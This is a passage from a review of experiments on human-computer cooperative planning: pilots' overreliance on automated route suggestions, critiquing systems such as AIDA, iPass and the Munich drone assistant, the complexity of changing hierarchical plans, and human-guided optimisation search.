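Several pilots in this group went wrong in the same way. They noted the eastern route, then produced a western one by drawing it or changing the constraints. The turbulence display showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the western route, so they rejected that route. They saw no other plausible option and went back to the eastern route without considering how the storms on either side of it might develop. One of them had compared the eastern route with the original before looking at the weather. After the session,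 he said he would prefer a western route to the one he had selected.

Psychologists call this way of choosing elimination by aspects. A person rejects an option because it fails on one criterion, without weighing its other merits. It was harmful here because the pilots applied it unevenly. They tested the western route and, when it failed, accepted the computer's route without applying the same test.

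By this report's definitions, the pilot who drew a western route and then returned to the eastern one did not ratify the machine's plan, because he had proposed an alternative. A count of the alternatives people originated would include his western route, even though the aircraft would still fly between the two storms. Whether people propose alternatives is therefore a separate measurement from whether those alternatives end up in the plan.

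One pilot who sketched his route still chose to go east, without any suggestion from the computer. He picked one fix at a time, preferring one because it was further from a storm, and never compared going east with going west. He too said afterwards that west was clearly preferable. Drawing leg by leg had made pilots look closely at a risky junction in the first case, but here it kept this pilot from considering the overall direction.

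Other sketchers found the search laborious. Two made six attempts each before settling on a route. Another's route went east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the more reasonable western detour. Some pilots also planned the first part of the flight using the forecast map when they needed the current one, apparently without noticing which map was on the screen.

This result is less certain than its reputation might suggest. Smith and colleagues say that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but the actual numbers were four pilots and one. Neither account reports a significance test for this comparison. The chi-square test the researchers used for route choices in the first two cases gives a p-value of about 0.30 here, so chance could easily produce a difference this large. Layton and colleagues warn in closing that a design could "induce"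 40% of pilots to choose a poor plan. But one sketcher in ten chose the same plan without a suggestion, so the suggestion can explain only part of that 40%. The sessions are better evidence of how a bad suggestion can survive comparison with other plans than of how often this happens.

### When pilots simply disagreed

The fourth case had fewer plausible routes. A flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans had to get around a single storm near Dallas. The northern detour was shorter, but pilots normally pass upwind of a storm, which meant going south. The southern detour used about 2% more fuel and took three more minutes. The storm was moving slowly north-east, and some pilots thought the added margin was worth the extra fuel and time.

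The computer suggested going north, and seven pilots in the automatic group did so, compared with five in each of the other groups. One pilot in each group kept to the original route at a higher altitude, and the rest went south. Layton and colleagues found no strong evidence that the design mattered here and thought the small number of plausible routes might explain why.

A pilot in the automatic group compared the computer's northern route with a southern one of his own and chose his own. A pilot in the constraints group requested a route twice, with different limits, and got the northern route both times, but he chose a southern route he had drawn himself to be sure of avoiding the storm. The researchers did not treat such choices as errors, because pilots can weigh fuel against safety differently or expect a storm to behave differently, and no objective standard could settle which of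 them was right. They therefore argued that people need tools for creating their own alternatives even when the computer's suggestions are good.

### Was it overreliance?

Layton and colleagues called excessive trust in the computer a "shallow" label for explaining the first and third cases. In the third case, pilots in the automatic group had produced and examined other routes, which does not fit blind trust. One sketcher also reached the same poor route without any suggestion to rely on. An account of what pilots looked at, and when, is more useful to a designer than the label because it identifies something the designer could change. The researchers were equally critical of the advice to keep people involved by automating less, since involvement had not kept that sketcher from reaching the poor route.

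Their argument succeeds against the claim that the pilots accepted the route without thinking, but is less successful against the weaker claim that pilots examined the computer's route less strictly than their own. Layton and colleagues' own description of the third case, in which pilots fell back on the suggestion by default, fits the weaker claim quite well, and someone could fairly call that behavior a kind of overreliance. The disagreement is partly about whether "overreliance" is a useful word when it covers so many different mistakes.

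The leg-by-leg explanation also rests on matching what the pilots said with what was on their screens. It is plausible, but sketchers also did more of the work than the others, looked at closer views of the map, and had no ready-made route as an alternative to their own. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the closer view only by showing it to pilots who already had the computer's suggestion, and none of the three groups received both.

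### Timing, practice and the dispatchers

The best evidence on timing comes from comparing the constraints group, who saw a computer route only if they asked for one, with the automatic group, who saw one immediately. Their final choices hardly differed. Nine pilots in each group took the computer's route in the first case, nine and ten went north in the second, three and four took the poor route in the third, and five and seven went north in the fourth. The large differences were between these two groups and the sketchers, who never saw a computer-generated route.

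Timing may still matter. Pilots with the constraints tool could use it before forming a plan, and the one who received the eastern route in the third case had looked only briefly at the weather before asking. The experiment therefore compared a suggestion that appeared immediately with one that a pilot could get almost immediately. A stricter test would withhold the suggestion until the pilot had recorded a route.

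Exploration differed between the two groups, but the fixed order of the cases makes it hard to say why. The number of pilots in the automatic group who worked out more than one class of route rose from none in the first case to four in the second, then nine in the third and fourth. Layton and colleagues attribute such changes to the way each design interacted with each weather problem. Practice with the tools could also have contributed, while two reasonable suggestions in a row may have made these pilots readier to accept the poor one that followed. Varying the order of the cases between pilots would have helped to separate these possibilities. Since only one suggestion was deliberately bad, the experiment also could not show whether pilots would learn to distrust a computer that was often wrong.

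The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who also help plan flights. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, investigated when the computer's suggestions influenced dispatchers, for better or worse, and how the suggestions changed their thinking. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, brought together the results from the dispatchers and the pilots.

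Their joint conclusion is that a suggestion made early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can significantly affect how that person assesses the situation and judges the alternatives. When brittleness leads the computer to make a poor recommendation, it can strongly influence the person towards a poor decision. This broadly agrees with the pilots' results and extends the conclusion to dispatchers, but it does not establish that the dispatchers made the same choices as the pilots in each case. The second experiment was identical to the first, so it also had a fixed order and a single deliberately bad suggestion. More participants make a chance result less likely, but they do not remove either problem.

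*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, a later study by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, examined how the transparency of an automated flight planner affected pilots' trust in it and reliance on it. As with the fire commanders, it is impossible to tell from agreement alone whether a pilot already had the same route in mind.

Flyways, a program for airline dispatchers, suggests improvements while a dispatcher is already working on a route, such as a slight change of path to get a better wind. Aerospace America reported that dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions during a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines that began in mid-2020. In the first storm case, nine in ten pilots took the computer's route, but comparing the two figures does not isolate the effect of timing. The tasks were different, and a dispatcher may reject a suggestion because it is bad, because it comes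 at an inconvenient moment, or because the existing route is good enough.

### Remedies that the pilots did not try

Layton and colleagues proposed several ways to get the benefit of the computer's search without losing the pilot's scrutiny. The computer could show the best route in each class, such as one north of the storm and one south, so that the pilot would have to look at the data to choose between them. It could also warn the pilot when a route came too close to a developing storm, or leave such routes out of its suggestions. Other researchers tested another approach, in which the person drafts a plan and the machine criticises it.

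They cautioned that pilots might fixate on the routes the computer displayed and miss a better one, or fail to notice that a suggestion was poor. Like Myers's generator of contrasting plans, a computer that supplied a good route in every class would leave the pilot mainly choosing among its suggestions, even if the flights were safer.

Another of their ideas would leave more of the planning to the pilot. The pilot would set a limit on turbulence, the computer would dim or hide every stretch of jet route that exceeded it, and the pilot would draw a route through what remained. This would combine steering with sketching, and the pilot would still have to choose each leg and look at the storm beside it.

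## Experiments in which the person drafts and the machine checks

Most of the pilots who had machine help saw a computer-generated route before they had drawn their own. A critiquing system, or critic, reverses that order. Hagglund (1993) defines it in *Introducing expert critiquing systems* as a program that reviews a decision or course of action the user has already proposed, points out risks and suggests improvements or alternatives.

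A critic can work with much less knowledge than a planner. A planner needs a model of the whole trip to draft a day in New York, while a critic given only a museum's closing time can still catch a visit that starts too late. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, considers critics well suited to open-ended problems, where building in complete knowledge is impractical, and to users unwilling to give up the decision.

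### The blood-bank critic

One of the few controlled tests of a critic involved diagnosis rather than planning. Blood bank technologists identify the antibodies in a patient's blood, and they make reasoning errors in the process. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) describe a critic for this task in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*. Across four test cases, technologists who worked with the critic had a significantly lower rate of misdiagnosis than a group with no decision support (p < 0.000005).

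That comparison shows that technologists did better with a critic than with no help, but not whether they would have done as well with an assistant that used the same expert knowledge to answer first. Whether the program answers first or critiques should matter most on cases it cannot handle. A wrong answer shown first may sway the person's judgement, as in the flight-planning experiments, while someone who has already worked through the case has their own answer to weigh against a mistaken objection. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, which went online in 2020, examines the errors technologists make on this task, explores designs for reducing them, and evaluates how those designs affect what users can do.

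Plans are harder to criticise than diagnoses. A blood sample either contains an antibody or doesn't, so an experimenter can mark an answer right or wrong. But a tour or a military mission can have many acceptable plans, and a machine critic may object to one of them only because it lacks information about why the person chose it.

### AI-MIX: checking a crowd's tour plans

In 2014, Manikonda, Chakraborti and colleagues at Arizona State University tried this arrangement on tour planning, using a system they describe in *AI-MIX*. A requester wrote a short description of the trip and listed wanted activities, such as a show or an Italian dinner. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, then suggested activities or criticised existing ones, and were paid 20 cents per contribution.

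The program generated comments by comparing costs and durations with the requester's limits and by matching the wording of each suggestion against a small model of tourist activities. If a worker suggested visiting a place, the program added three items to the shared to-do list: how to get there, the entrance fee and the visiting hours. Other workers could then fill these in. The group called this "reversed" mixed-initiative planning because people do the planning and the program guides them.

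The main comparison was between a version that checked only costs and durations and one that also added to-do items of this kind. The second attracted 39 responses and the first 28. The second also left more to-do items unfinished, 10.5 per job compared with 3.83, partly because the program kept adding them. None of the tours was complete when the jobs expired. *Herding the Crowd* (Manikonda, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2017), a longer account, reports an average time per contribution of 1 minute 26 seconds with the extra items and 3 minutes 9 seconds without them. Clearer requests may have saved people time, but answering a narrow question is also less work.

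The evidence on plan quality is weaker. Manikonda and colleagues judged the plans themselves and printed one New York list from each version. They called the simpler version's list redundant because three of its six entries were about going to a show. The list they preferred was more detailed, but three of its nine entries were lunches and two were musicals.

Workers could not tell which criticisms came from the program and which came from other workers. They acted on seven of the program's 45 criticisms and none of the eight written by people. The researchers took this as a sign that workers found the program's criticisms more relevant, but acknowledged that they may have been easier to address. The sample is also very small. If workers had been equally likely to act on any of the 53 criticisms, chance alone would have left all eight human ones untouched about 29% of the time.

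A second test compared the full system with a reduced one that had no to-do items from the planner, no criticisms and no automatic scheduling. Ten graduate students contributed an average of 2.4 suggestions each to the full system and 2.0 to the reduced one. Eleven others voted on the two plans without knowing which system had produced which, and the full system's plan won by seven votes to four. If voters had no preference, a margin at least that wide would occur by chance more than half the time.

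People supplied the activities in both tests, but the program often chose what to ask them. A worker who answered a prompt about what to eat for lunch chose the food, but the idea of including lunch came from the program. In the second test, the full system also arranged the activities into a timetable, which may be what voters liked. One voter gave "I don't need to think at all" as the reason for their choice.

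### Study plans: error messages and suggested courses

The same university later built RADAR, a planning assistant for fire chiefs. When the chief picks a goal, RADAR automatically displays the steps every workable plan must include. Because fire chiefs are hard to recruit for experiments, *RADAR* (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of a sister system, iPass, with students drawing up a plan of study for a graduate degree. A valid plan needed 30 credits, three courses in a specialisation, two research courses, a committee whose chair worked in that specialisation, and a thesis defence in the last semester.

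iPass gave feedback only when the student pressed a button. All participants had a button that showed whether the plan was valid, but not why. One group had only this button. A second could also request validation, which identified the step that broke a rule, such as a graduate course without its prerequisite. A third could instead request suggestions, and the planner then kept the student's steps and added whatever the plan still lacked. A fourth group had both tools.

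Fifty-six participants, most of them graduate students, made two plans each, with 20 minutes per plan. Those with both tools finished significantly faster than those with no tools, but neither tool produced a significant saving by itself. The measured time also included writing feedback, and the group without tools wrote significantly more about the features they wanted, so the saving in planning time may be smaller than the measured difference.

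Plan quality mainly meant validity. Many participants without tools never reached a valid plan, and this group had the fewest people who were happy with the result. About half of those who could ask for suggestions were happy with their plans. Grover and colleagues noticed that participants with both tools asked for features that reflected their personal preferences, apparently because following the rules was no longer the main difficulty.

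Validation left the student to work out how to fix the plan, whereas a suggestion could fill an almost empty plan and make the student an editor of the machine's draft. Participants who had the suggestion button pressed it about four times on average, then deleted and added many items. The researchers concluded that the planner had missed preferences it had not been given. They did not count how many courses in the finished plans came from the student and how many from the planner, although they could have, because the interface showed the planner's additions in a different colour.

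In their comments, participants favoured validation over suggestions because it identified specific errors when they were stuck, but the difference was not statistically significant. They rarely used a further option that explained the planner's suggestions, opening it less than once each on average.

### Munich: completing the pilot's plan in order to judge it

Researchers at the Universität der Bundeswehr München, the German armed forces' university in Munich, worked on a harder version of the problem, in which a helicopter carries troops into hostile territory while three drones scout the route and landing site ahead of it. The helicopter's commander directs the drones from the cockpit by giving each a series of tasks on a map, and may have to replan in flight when a drone finds a threat or a new order arrives.

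A half-finished plan is hard for a critic to judge. *The MMP*, a 2011 paper by Strenzke and Schulte, describes a solution that runs two copies of the planner each time the commander enters a task. One copy treats the commander's tasks as fixed and adds what is missing, and the result serves as a best guess at the plan the commander has in mind. The other plans the mission from scratch, without those tasks. An objective function scores both plans, penalizing risks to the crew and aircraft, departures from the mission order, and long flight paths. A large gap between the scores suggests that something the commander entered is making the plan worse.

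The completed plan also contained times, so the assistant could work out when a drone would run out of tasks. It displayed a warning only when the commander was about to fall behind, for example that the first drone needed a follow-up task. The commander could enter a task or press a button for a proposal, then accept or reject it. The assistant compared scores only in special cases, so its warnings mostly concerned missing tasks rather than poor ones. For the helicopter's own route, by contrast, the machine wrote the draft and the commander could ask for a better one.

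Strenzke (2019) reports the full experiment in *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence*. Eight German Army pilots flew simulated missions with and without the assistant. The assistant made no significant difference to how well the drones scouted ahead of the helicopter, the main measure of plan quality. Overall workload did not change significantly either, but commanders felt less time pressure and knew the drones' upcoming tasks better.

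The assistant may not have caused even those two gains. Missions without it took place over northern Germany and missions with it over southern Germany, and the software that helped the other pilot changed at the same time. The first four pilots also flew the unassisted missions first, so they had more practice by the time they used the assistant.

The assistant intervened 79 times in eight simulation runs. Pilots followed 55 of its 74 pieces of advice and accepted 14 of its 17 proposals, so some interventions must have included both advice and a proposal. Pilots who accepted a proposal were ratifying the machine's choice, but those who followed advice could have entered a task of their own or asked for the machine's. The total for advice followed includes both responses.

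The planner's scores are the clearest sign of what the pilots added. Across 395 planning requests, the plans built around the pilots' tasks had an average best cost of about 4,542, compared with about 9 for plans that ignored those tasks. Lower is better, so the pilots made their plans worse by the planner's measure. The planner sent as many drones as possible along the main route, while the pilots usually sent two there and the third along an alternative route in case the main one became dangerous. Because the planner did not allow for uncertainty, it counted the third drone's trip as waste. Strenzke suggests that this explains part of the gap.

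The pilots' tasks sometimes improved the plan even by the machine's measure. In one case from the 2011 paper, the plan built around those tasks began to score better than the plan made without them after 16 seconds of search.

The machine's drafts could also fail badly. In some follow-up missions, the planner had the troops walk to their destination instead of being picked up by helicopter. The developers had penalized marching and barred troops from crossing the front line on foot, but these troops were already behind it. The plan broke no rule in the model, so the planner reported no error. Pilots could see that the plan was wrong but not why. This fault was easier to spot than a route that passes slightly too close to a storm.

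### An agent that varies how much it intervenes

The Munich institute later built an agent with three levels of intervention. At the lowest level it only corrected errors, at the middle level it proposed one step at a time, and at the highest it proposed several steps for several aircraft at once. It was designed to intervene as little and as late as possible and to leave the pilot as much of the work as they could manage. The level depended on the phase of the mission, and a separate program could change it after estimating the pilot's workload.

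Eight helicopter pilots tested the agent in crews of two, with one member of each crew responsible for planning. During initial planning on the ground, the agent made no proposals in 70% of cases. In the other six cases it proposed single steps, which the pilots ignored or rejected.

The results were very different in flight, where pilots accepted most of the agent's proposals. When a threat appeared on the helicopter's route, the agent immediately calculated a detour, and pilots accepted 13 of the 18 detours. In three of the other cases they switched to an alternative route already in the plan, and in two they drew a new route by hand. When the mission's objective changed, the agent usually proposed a new helicopter route and the drone tasks to go with it, and pilots accepted the proposal in 90% of cases.

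The pilots rated these larger proposals as helpful but found some hard to understand. Every mission in the trial used the agent, so the results cannot show whether it improved the plans. They do show that the pilots and the machine can switch roles quickly. The pilots drafted when they had time to spare, and did not want interruptions. Once a threat appeared, the machine drafted and the pilots mostly approved, since an immediate detour left them little time to propose their own first.

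### Why a small change can be hard to check

All these systems must check whether a plan still works after a person changes it. In Munich, planning around the pilot's tasks was harder than planning without them. On 117 requests, only the planner that ignored the pilot's tasks found a plan before the next request arrived, while on 43 only the planner that included them did. Pilots said they would tolerate a wait of about 35 seconds for replanning over hostile territory.

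*Change the Plan* (Behnke, Höller and colleagues, 2016) analyses the difficulty mathematically. In classical planning, a plan is valid if each step is possible when its turn comes and the goal holds after the last step. If the user adds, removes or replaces a step, the program can quickly check the new sequence by running through it.

A hierarchical planner, like the one Myers worked with, must also check that its library of methods for breaking down tasks could have produced the plan. Suppose a Mars rover has two methods for examining a rock. One is to take an ordinary photograph and then a sample. The other is to calibrate the infrared camera, take an infrared picture and then a sample. A scientist changes a plan that uses the first method by asking for an infrared picture instead of the photograph. Even if the rover could carry out the new sequence, neither method produces it, because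 the calibration is missing.

This is easy to see with one rock. With 40 steps and many overlapping methods, the program has to work out which steps could belong together, and the number of possible groupings can grow very quickly. Behnke and colleagues prove that adding, removing or replacing a step is NP-complete in hierarchical planning. Changing the order of two steps is NP-complete too. A program can quickly verify a breakdown of the task once it has one, but finding one is as hard as a large family of difficult search problems.

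Requests become harder still when the planner may rearrange the rest of the plan to fit them. If the user asks for any plan that puts one action before another, or any plan that includes certain actions, the problem is undecidable in general. A program can eventually find such a plan if one exists, but no program can always recognise when none does. Behnke and colleagues therefore advise designers to provide a fallback, such as switching to a more limited question after a certain time.

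These are worst-case results, and many everyday requests will be easy. They also assume that a plan must follow the library's methods. A designer could instead accept any sequence that the rover can carry out, which would let the person propose plans that the modellers had not foreseen. But the methods often contain rules that appear nowhere else, such as the need for calibration, so the program would lose much of its ability to check those plans.

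### What drafting first secures

A critic has nothing to check until a person proposes a plan, so the plan starts with the person as long as the system requires them to draft one. The suggestion button in iPass and the immediate detours in Munich both let people skip drafting, and many did.

The drawback is that people have to search for a plan themselves, which takes time. None of these experiments timed a machine that only critiques against one that always drafts first, so the size of the delay is unknown. The pilots were ready to accept large proposals in flight, which suggests that the delay matters most when time is short.

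People's search errors also stay in the plan unless the critic can detect them. The pilots who sketched routes into headwinds had broken no rule, so a validity check like the one in iPass would have passed their plans. The Munich assistant's warnings about missing tasks would not have helped either, because the routes were complete.

To catch an error of that kind, the critic has to find a better plan of its own and comment when the pilots' plan is sufficiently worse, as Strenzke and Schulte intended. The designer has to choose how much worse it must be to trigger a comment. A low threshold would catch more poor routes, but it would also produce more objections to the third drone on the alternative route, which the pilots had sent there on purpose.

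## Experiments in which people steer an optimisation algorithm

A person can also guide a machine's search for a better plan by telling it where to look. Without guidance, an optimising program may never reach a good plan that is very different from its current one. These experiments are easier to score than the earlier ones because the objective function gives every plan a number. Researchers can therefore ask how much longer the machine would have needed to find an equally good plan alone.

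### How local search gets stuck

Most routing and scheduling problems have too many possible solutions to check one by one. Local search starts from one complete solution and looks only at its neighbours, the solutions that a single small change (a "move") would produce. It switches to a better neighbour and repeats until no neighbour is better. The result is a local optimum, which may be far worse than solutions more than one move away.

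Suppose a van with a limited driving distance has to deliver as many packages as it can, and a search algorithm plans its route by adding or removing one customer at a time. The route includes a long detour to ten customers in a remote corner of the map. Removing one of them loses packages and saves almost no distance, because the van still has to visit the other nine. Removing all ten would free enough distance to serve many more customers closer to the depot. A search that looks only one or two moves ahead will not find this improvement, but a person looking at the map might.

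The Human-Guided Search project at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories in Massachusetts divided the work between the user and the computer. In *Human-Guided Simple Search* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2000), the computer only climbed to the nearest local optimum. The user picked out promising regions and helped the search escape when it got stuck.

The screen shows one current solution. The user can change it by hand, start a search from it, stop the search, or go back to an earlier solution. Before starting a search, the user can also give each element of the problem, such as each customer, a high, medium or low mobility. Every move the computer makes must operate on a high-mobility element and leave low-mobility elements alone. Medium-mobility elements can shift only to accommodate a high-mobility one.

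A small example shows how much this narrows the search. Seven elements stand in order from 1 to 7, and the only move is to swap two neighbours. Element 3 has low mobility, 5 and 6 have medium, and the rest have high. Nothing can get past element 3, so 1 and 2 stay on its left, where they have two possible orders. The four elements on its right would have 24 orders, but 5 and 6 can't swap with each other, so 5 always comes before 6 and only 12 orders remain. That leaves 2 × 12 = 24 reachable orders out of 5,040. (The project's own survey, by Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2009), in *Human-guided search*, gives 12 for this example, which is the count for the right-hand side alone.)

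With 210 times fewer orders to consider, the computer can examine longer combinations of moves in the same time. But the user may have frozen the wrong element. If the best order has element 3 at the end, the search cannot find it until the user changes the setting.

### Guided tabu search

The first version of the system used an exhaustive search of single moves, then pairs, then triples. Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2002), in *Human-Guided Tabu Search*, added a stronger method that can leave some local optima unaided. Tabu search makes the best move available even if the solution gets worse, and temporarily forbids moves that would take it straight back. In the guided version, the program forbids moves by changing mobilities, so users can see its restrictions in the same colours as their own. It works as follows:

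1. The program lists all the moves that the current mobilities allow and scores the solution that each would produce.
2. It makes the best of these moves, even if the new solution is worse than the current one.
3. If the new solution is the best so far, the program saves it and restores the user's original mobilities.
4. If not, the program sets the elements it has just altered to medium mobility for a fixed number of rounds, so that two elements that have just swapped cannot swap back.
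5. It also checks whether its recent moves have kept altering the same elements. If they have, it sets the most frequently altered ones to medium for one round, which forces it to work elsewhere.
6. It returns to the first step and continues until the user stops it.

The check in step 5 depends on a "minimum diversity" setting between 0 and 1. The program ranks the elements from most to least often altered, and an element's diversity is its rank divided by the number of elements. In one test problem, untangling a diagram, five minutes of search without a user left an average of 85 line crossings at a setting of 0 and 37.9 at 0.8. For the first experiment, the researchers fixed the setting at the value that had worked best in preliminary runs, so even the "unguided" search benefited from some human tuning.

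### Ten minutes with a person against hours without

Seven students from nearby universities took part in the first experiment, each after two to four hours of training. Klau and colleagues wanted to show only that some people can guide a search. One problem, Delivery, was the van problem with 300 customers. The other, Crossing, was the diagram problem, in which the user had to rearrange nodes within their rows so that as few connecting lines as possible crossed. For each problem, the researchers made 20 comparisons between a ten-minute guided session and up to 150 minutes of the same algorithm running alone.

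| Minutes of unguided search | Delivery: guided result better / worse | Crossing: guided result better / worse / equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 / 4 | 14 / 3 / 3 |
| 20 | 10 / 10 | 11 / 6 / 3 |
| 30 | 10 / 10 | 11 / 6 / 3 |
| 60 | 8 / 12 | 10 / 8 / 2 |
| 90 | 8 / 12 | 10 / 8 / 2 |
| 120 | 6 / 14 | 9 / 9 / 2 |
| 150 | 4 / 16 | 9 / 9 / 2 |

Guided search did better than unguided search in the same amount of time. Unguided search took an average of 61 minutes in Delivery and 79 minutes in Crossing to match the result of ten minutes of guidance.

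Human guidance looks less effective when wins and losses are weighted by size. By this measure, the unguided search had drawn level in Delivery after about 20 minutes and was already slightly ahead in Crossing. After 150 minutes, guided wins in Crossing were by an average of 2.33 crossings and losses by 6.89. The average catching-up time gives a more favourable picture of guidance because it is raised by nine Crossing trials in which the machine had still not caught up after 150 minutes. The average score is shifted in the machine's favour by a few trials in which the guided user finished far behind.

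People who guided the older exhaustive search got worse results than those who guided tabu search. Unguided tabu search matched the exhaustive-search group's results after 29 minutes in Delivery and 25 in Crossing. Human guidance therefore remained useful even with the better algorithm.

In a second experiment, experienced users, including some of the researchers, had half an hour to improve solutions from five hours of machine search. They improved the average Delivery score from 61.46 to 60.86 (lower is better), while ten more hours of unguided search reached 60.94. In a factory scheduling problem, they cut the finishing time from 958 to 952.33, compared with 954 for the machine. In Crossing, the machine did better after ten more hours, averaging 250.75 crossings against the users' 251.13, because it found a much better solution in one case. All these gains were around 1% or less, and there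 were only 18 trials.

On the smaller diagrams, a set of standard graph-drawing methods was a slightly stronger baseline than unguided tabu search, averaging 36.63 crossings compared with 37.9 for the best unguided tabu result. On the larger diagrams, the standard methods averaged 252.13 crossings, slightly worse than the guided users.

Klau and colleagues report that when the search got stuck, users made several changes by hand, usually worsening the score, and then restarted the search. Sometimes they also set mobilities to stop it from returning to the old solution. Most attempts failed, but a series of them often produced a new best solution. Efficient users planned the next attempt while the computer worked on the current one. In Delivery, a good strategy was to remove a cluster of distant customers and set them to low mobility so that the search could not add them back.

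A user who does this has edited the route and steered the search, and has arguably also outlined an alternative route that leaves out that part of the map, with the computer filling in the rest. Someone who only sets a few customers to high mobility has steered the search without proposing a route. The project's software could log user behaviour, but the published comparisons concern scores, so they do not show how much each kind of action contributed to the improvement.

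### Truck routes and rectangles

The project's most widely known result concerns vehicle routing, in which trucks with limited capacity have to reach customers within set hours. On a standard set of test problems, 90 minutes of computation followed by 90 minutes of human guidance produced solutions that needed 11.88 trucks on average, compared with 12.06 when the same algorithm ran alone for 20 hours. The best known solutions needed 11.5.

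Human guidance closed about a third of the gap between the unguided algorithm's result and the best known solutions. The guided result matched the best from any single algorithm up to 1999, although the underlying search was very simple. This is good evidence that people can make up for a weak algorithm, but weaker evidence that they would add as much to a strong one.

Packing is the clearest case of people finding solutions that the machine could not. The task was to fit rectangles into a strip of fixed width with the smallest possible total height. The program tried many orders of the rectangles, mostly with the larger ones first, and placed each rectangle as low and then as far left as it would go. Users could freeze the well-packed parts of a solution and have the program rework the rest, or move rectangles themselves.

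The program first ran alone for two hours on each of 15 packing problems, which had between 49 and 97 rectangles. Its packings were 3.3% to 4.3% taller than the optimum on average. A user then tried to get one percentage point closer to the optimum and succeeded every time within half an hour, taking about 15 minutes on average. When both users and the program could rotate the rectangles, the program's packings improved, but on ten problems users still gained another percentage point in an average of 23 minutes.

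Klau and colleagues acknowledge that this was not quite a direct comparison, since the users had a target score to aim for. But they report that people's repairs often produced packings that the program could not have found with any order of rectangles. Its placement rule excluded them, so more computing time would not have helped.

Users found it hard to guide the search in a simplified protein-folding problem, which requires bending a chain on a grid so that certain units end up next to each other. The researchers contributed mainly by improving the algorithm. While trying to make manual editing less tedious, they devised a move that pulls the neighbouring units along behind the one the user has moved. They then added this move to the automatic search, which found better folds than any previously published for the three longest test chains they had found in the literature. A log of a planning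 session would not show this human contribution.

### Where to search, what to move and when to stop

People do several tasks when they guide an optimisation algorithm, so a good final score does not show which tasks helped. *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization* (Scott, Lesh and Klau, 2001) tested three of these tasks separately, using truck routes for 100 customers. Each of the three participants had already used the system for at least eight hours.

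In the first task, participants set the mobilities and the computer then searched for two minutes. These focused searches improved 63.3% of the schedules. A search with every customer set to high improved 50%, because the researchers had chosen the schedules to produce that figure. All three participants' searches were ahead of the unfocused one for the first 30 to 40 seconds, but only one still was after two minutes. People had apparently picked good places for a short search, and a longer search then found improvements elsewhere.

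The second task required participants to pick individual customers whose reassignment could form part of an improving move. About 10.9% of customers qualified, so random picks would have been right at that rate. Two participants did better, at 15.8% and 19.1%, and the third did worse, at 9.2%. Overall, 12.2% of the customers they picked qualified, barely above chance. The participants found the task infuriating, and one complained that choosing the best customer to move was "what the computer is good at".

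Participants did much better at deciding when to stop. The computer reported the best improvement found so far, and they could end the search at any point within two minutes. They stopped after a little under a minute on average, with between 74% and 81% of the improvement that the full two minutes would have brought. Stopping every search at 60 seconds would have brought 68%, and reaching 80% would have required a fixed limit of 90 seconds. The participants' timing made sessions more efficient but added nothing to the content of the plan.

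Three participants are too few for firm conclusions, and Scott and colleagues called the work preliminary. They then gave two novices two hours of training and about 40 focusing trials each. Searches focused by the novices improved 68.4% of schedules, compared with 55.7% for unfocused searches, so the advantage was not limited to experienced users.

The two novices often succeeded on different schedules. On 58% of schedules, their scores differed by at least half of the maximum possible improvement. The three experienced participants had also disagreed about where to look. They all gave the same mobility to 86% of customers on one schedule, but to none on another. Several people guiding separate searches might find more than any one of them, as with the parking ideas that Gettys pooled, and Scott and colleagues suggested designing such systems for groups.

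### Strategies in words

People can also steer a program by describing a strategy, as Myers's advice system allowed, or by changing an algorithm's priorities during a drone mission. *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users' High-level Strategies* (Kim, Banks and Shah, 2017) states that nobody had measured the benefits of Myers's approach when it first appeared, and reports an experiment that measured the benefits of a similar approach.

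Thirty-six people, mostly students, each worked on two problems from an international competition for automated planners. One involved flying passengers between cities, and the other involved assigning observations to satellites. Participants had 30 minutes per problem to write down a strategy and a complete plan without seeing a machine's draft. The experiment therefore recorded each person's own plan first, which most studies of joint planning do not do.

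Two experimenters translated the strategies into preferences that a planner could use. One participant, for example, wanted all the passengers to meet in a particular city, which became a condition that at some point in the plan everyone is there. The planner then looked for the plan with the lowest total of

cost of the actions + penalties for the preferences that the plan breaks.

The penalties for a strategy added up to 20% of the problem's estimated cost. Breaking a preference only adds a penalty, so the planner can abandon a bad strategy, which Myers's planner could not do under strict enforcement.

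The experimenters encoded 53 of the 72 strategies. The rest were too vague, such as one to "pass by any bottlenecks". Fifteen of the 53 needed a new variable in the planner's model, for example to count how often the satellites calibrated their instruments. Those participants had thought of a useful quantity, but an expert had to add it to the model.

Each problem came in three versions. The basic one counted actions, the second added quantities such as fuel, and the third added timing. Twelve people worked on each version. The table gives the average costs, and lower is better.

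| Problem | Planner alone | Planner with people's strategies | People's own plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers, basic | 53 | 52.1 | 44.7 |
| Passengers, quantities | 18,210 | 15,840 | 7,869 |
| Passengers, timing | 806 | 707 | 656 |
| Satellites, basic | 43 | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Satellites, quantities | 199.8 | 168 | 157.8 |
| Satellites, timing | 51 | 46 | 40.3 |

Kim and colleagues report that strategies improved plans by 12.6% on average, which matches the average for the four problems with quantities or timing. The improvement was statistically significant in each of those four. The average over all six problems is about 8%. In the basic satellite problem, the planner's own plan was already optimal, so a strategy could not improve it.

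More surprisingly, the last column shows that in five of the six problems, people's own plans were better on average than those the planner made with their strategies. In the passenger problem with quantities, the plan cost was about half as high. (Six of the 72 handwritten plans were invalid, mostly because of arithmetic errors or unmet goals.) The strategies evidently conveyed only part of what people had worked out. In the same passenger problem, 12% of a person's actions appeared in the planner's unaided plan and 24% in the plan it made with the strategy.

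For these problems, treating the person only as a source of advice wasted a good plan. The experiment did not include a planner that started from the person's complete plan and tried to improve it, which might have combined human and machine planning better. Kim and colleagues also chose problems that people could solve in half an hour, and they expected much larger ones to overwhelm people. The planners dated from 2011 and 2012.

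### Control and trust

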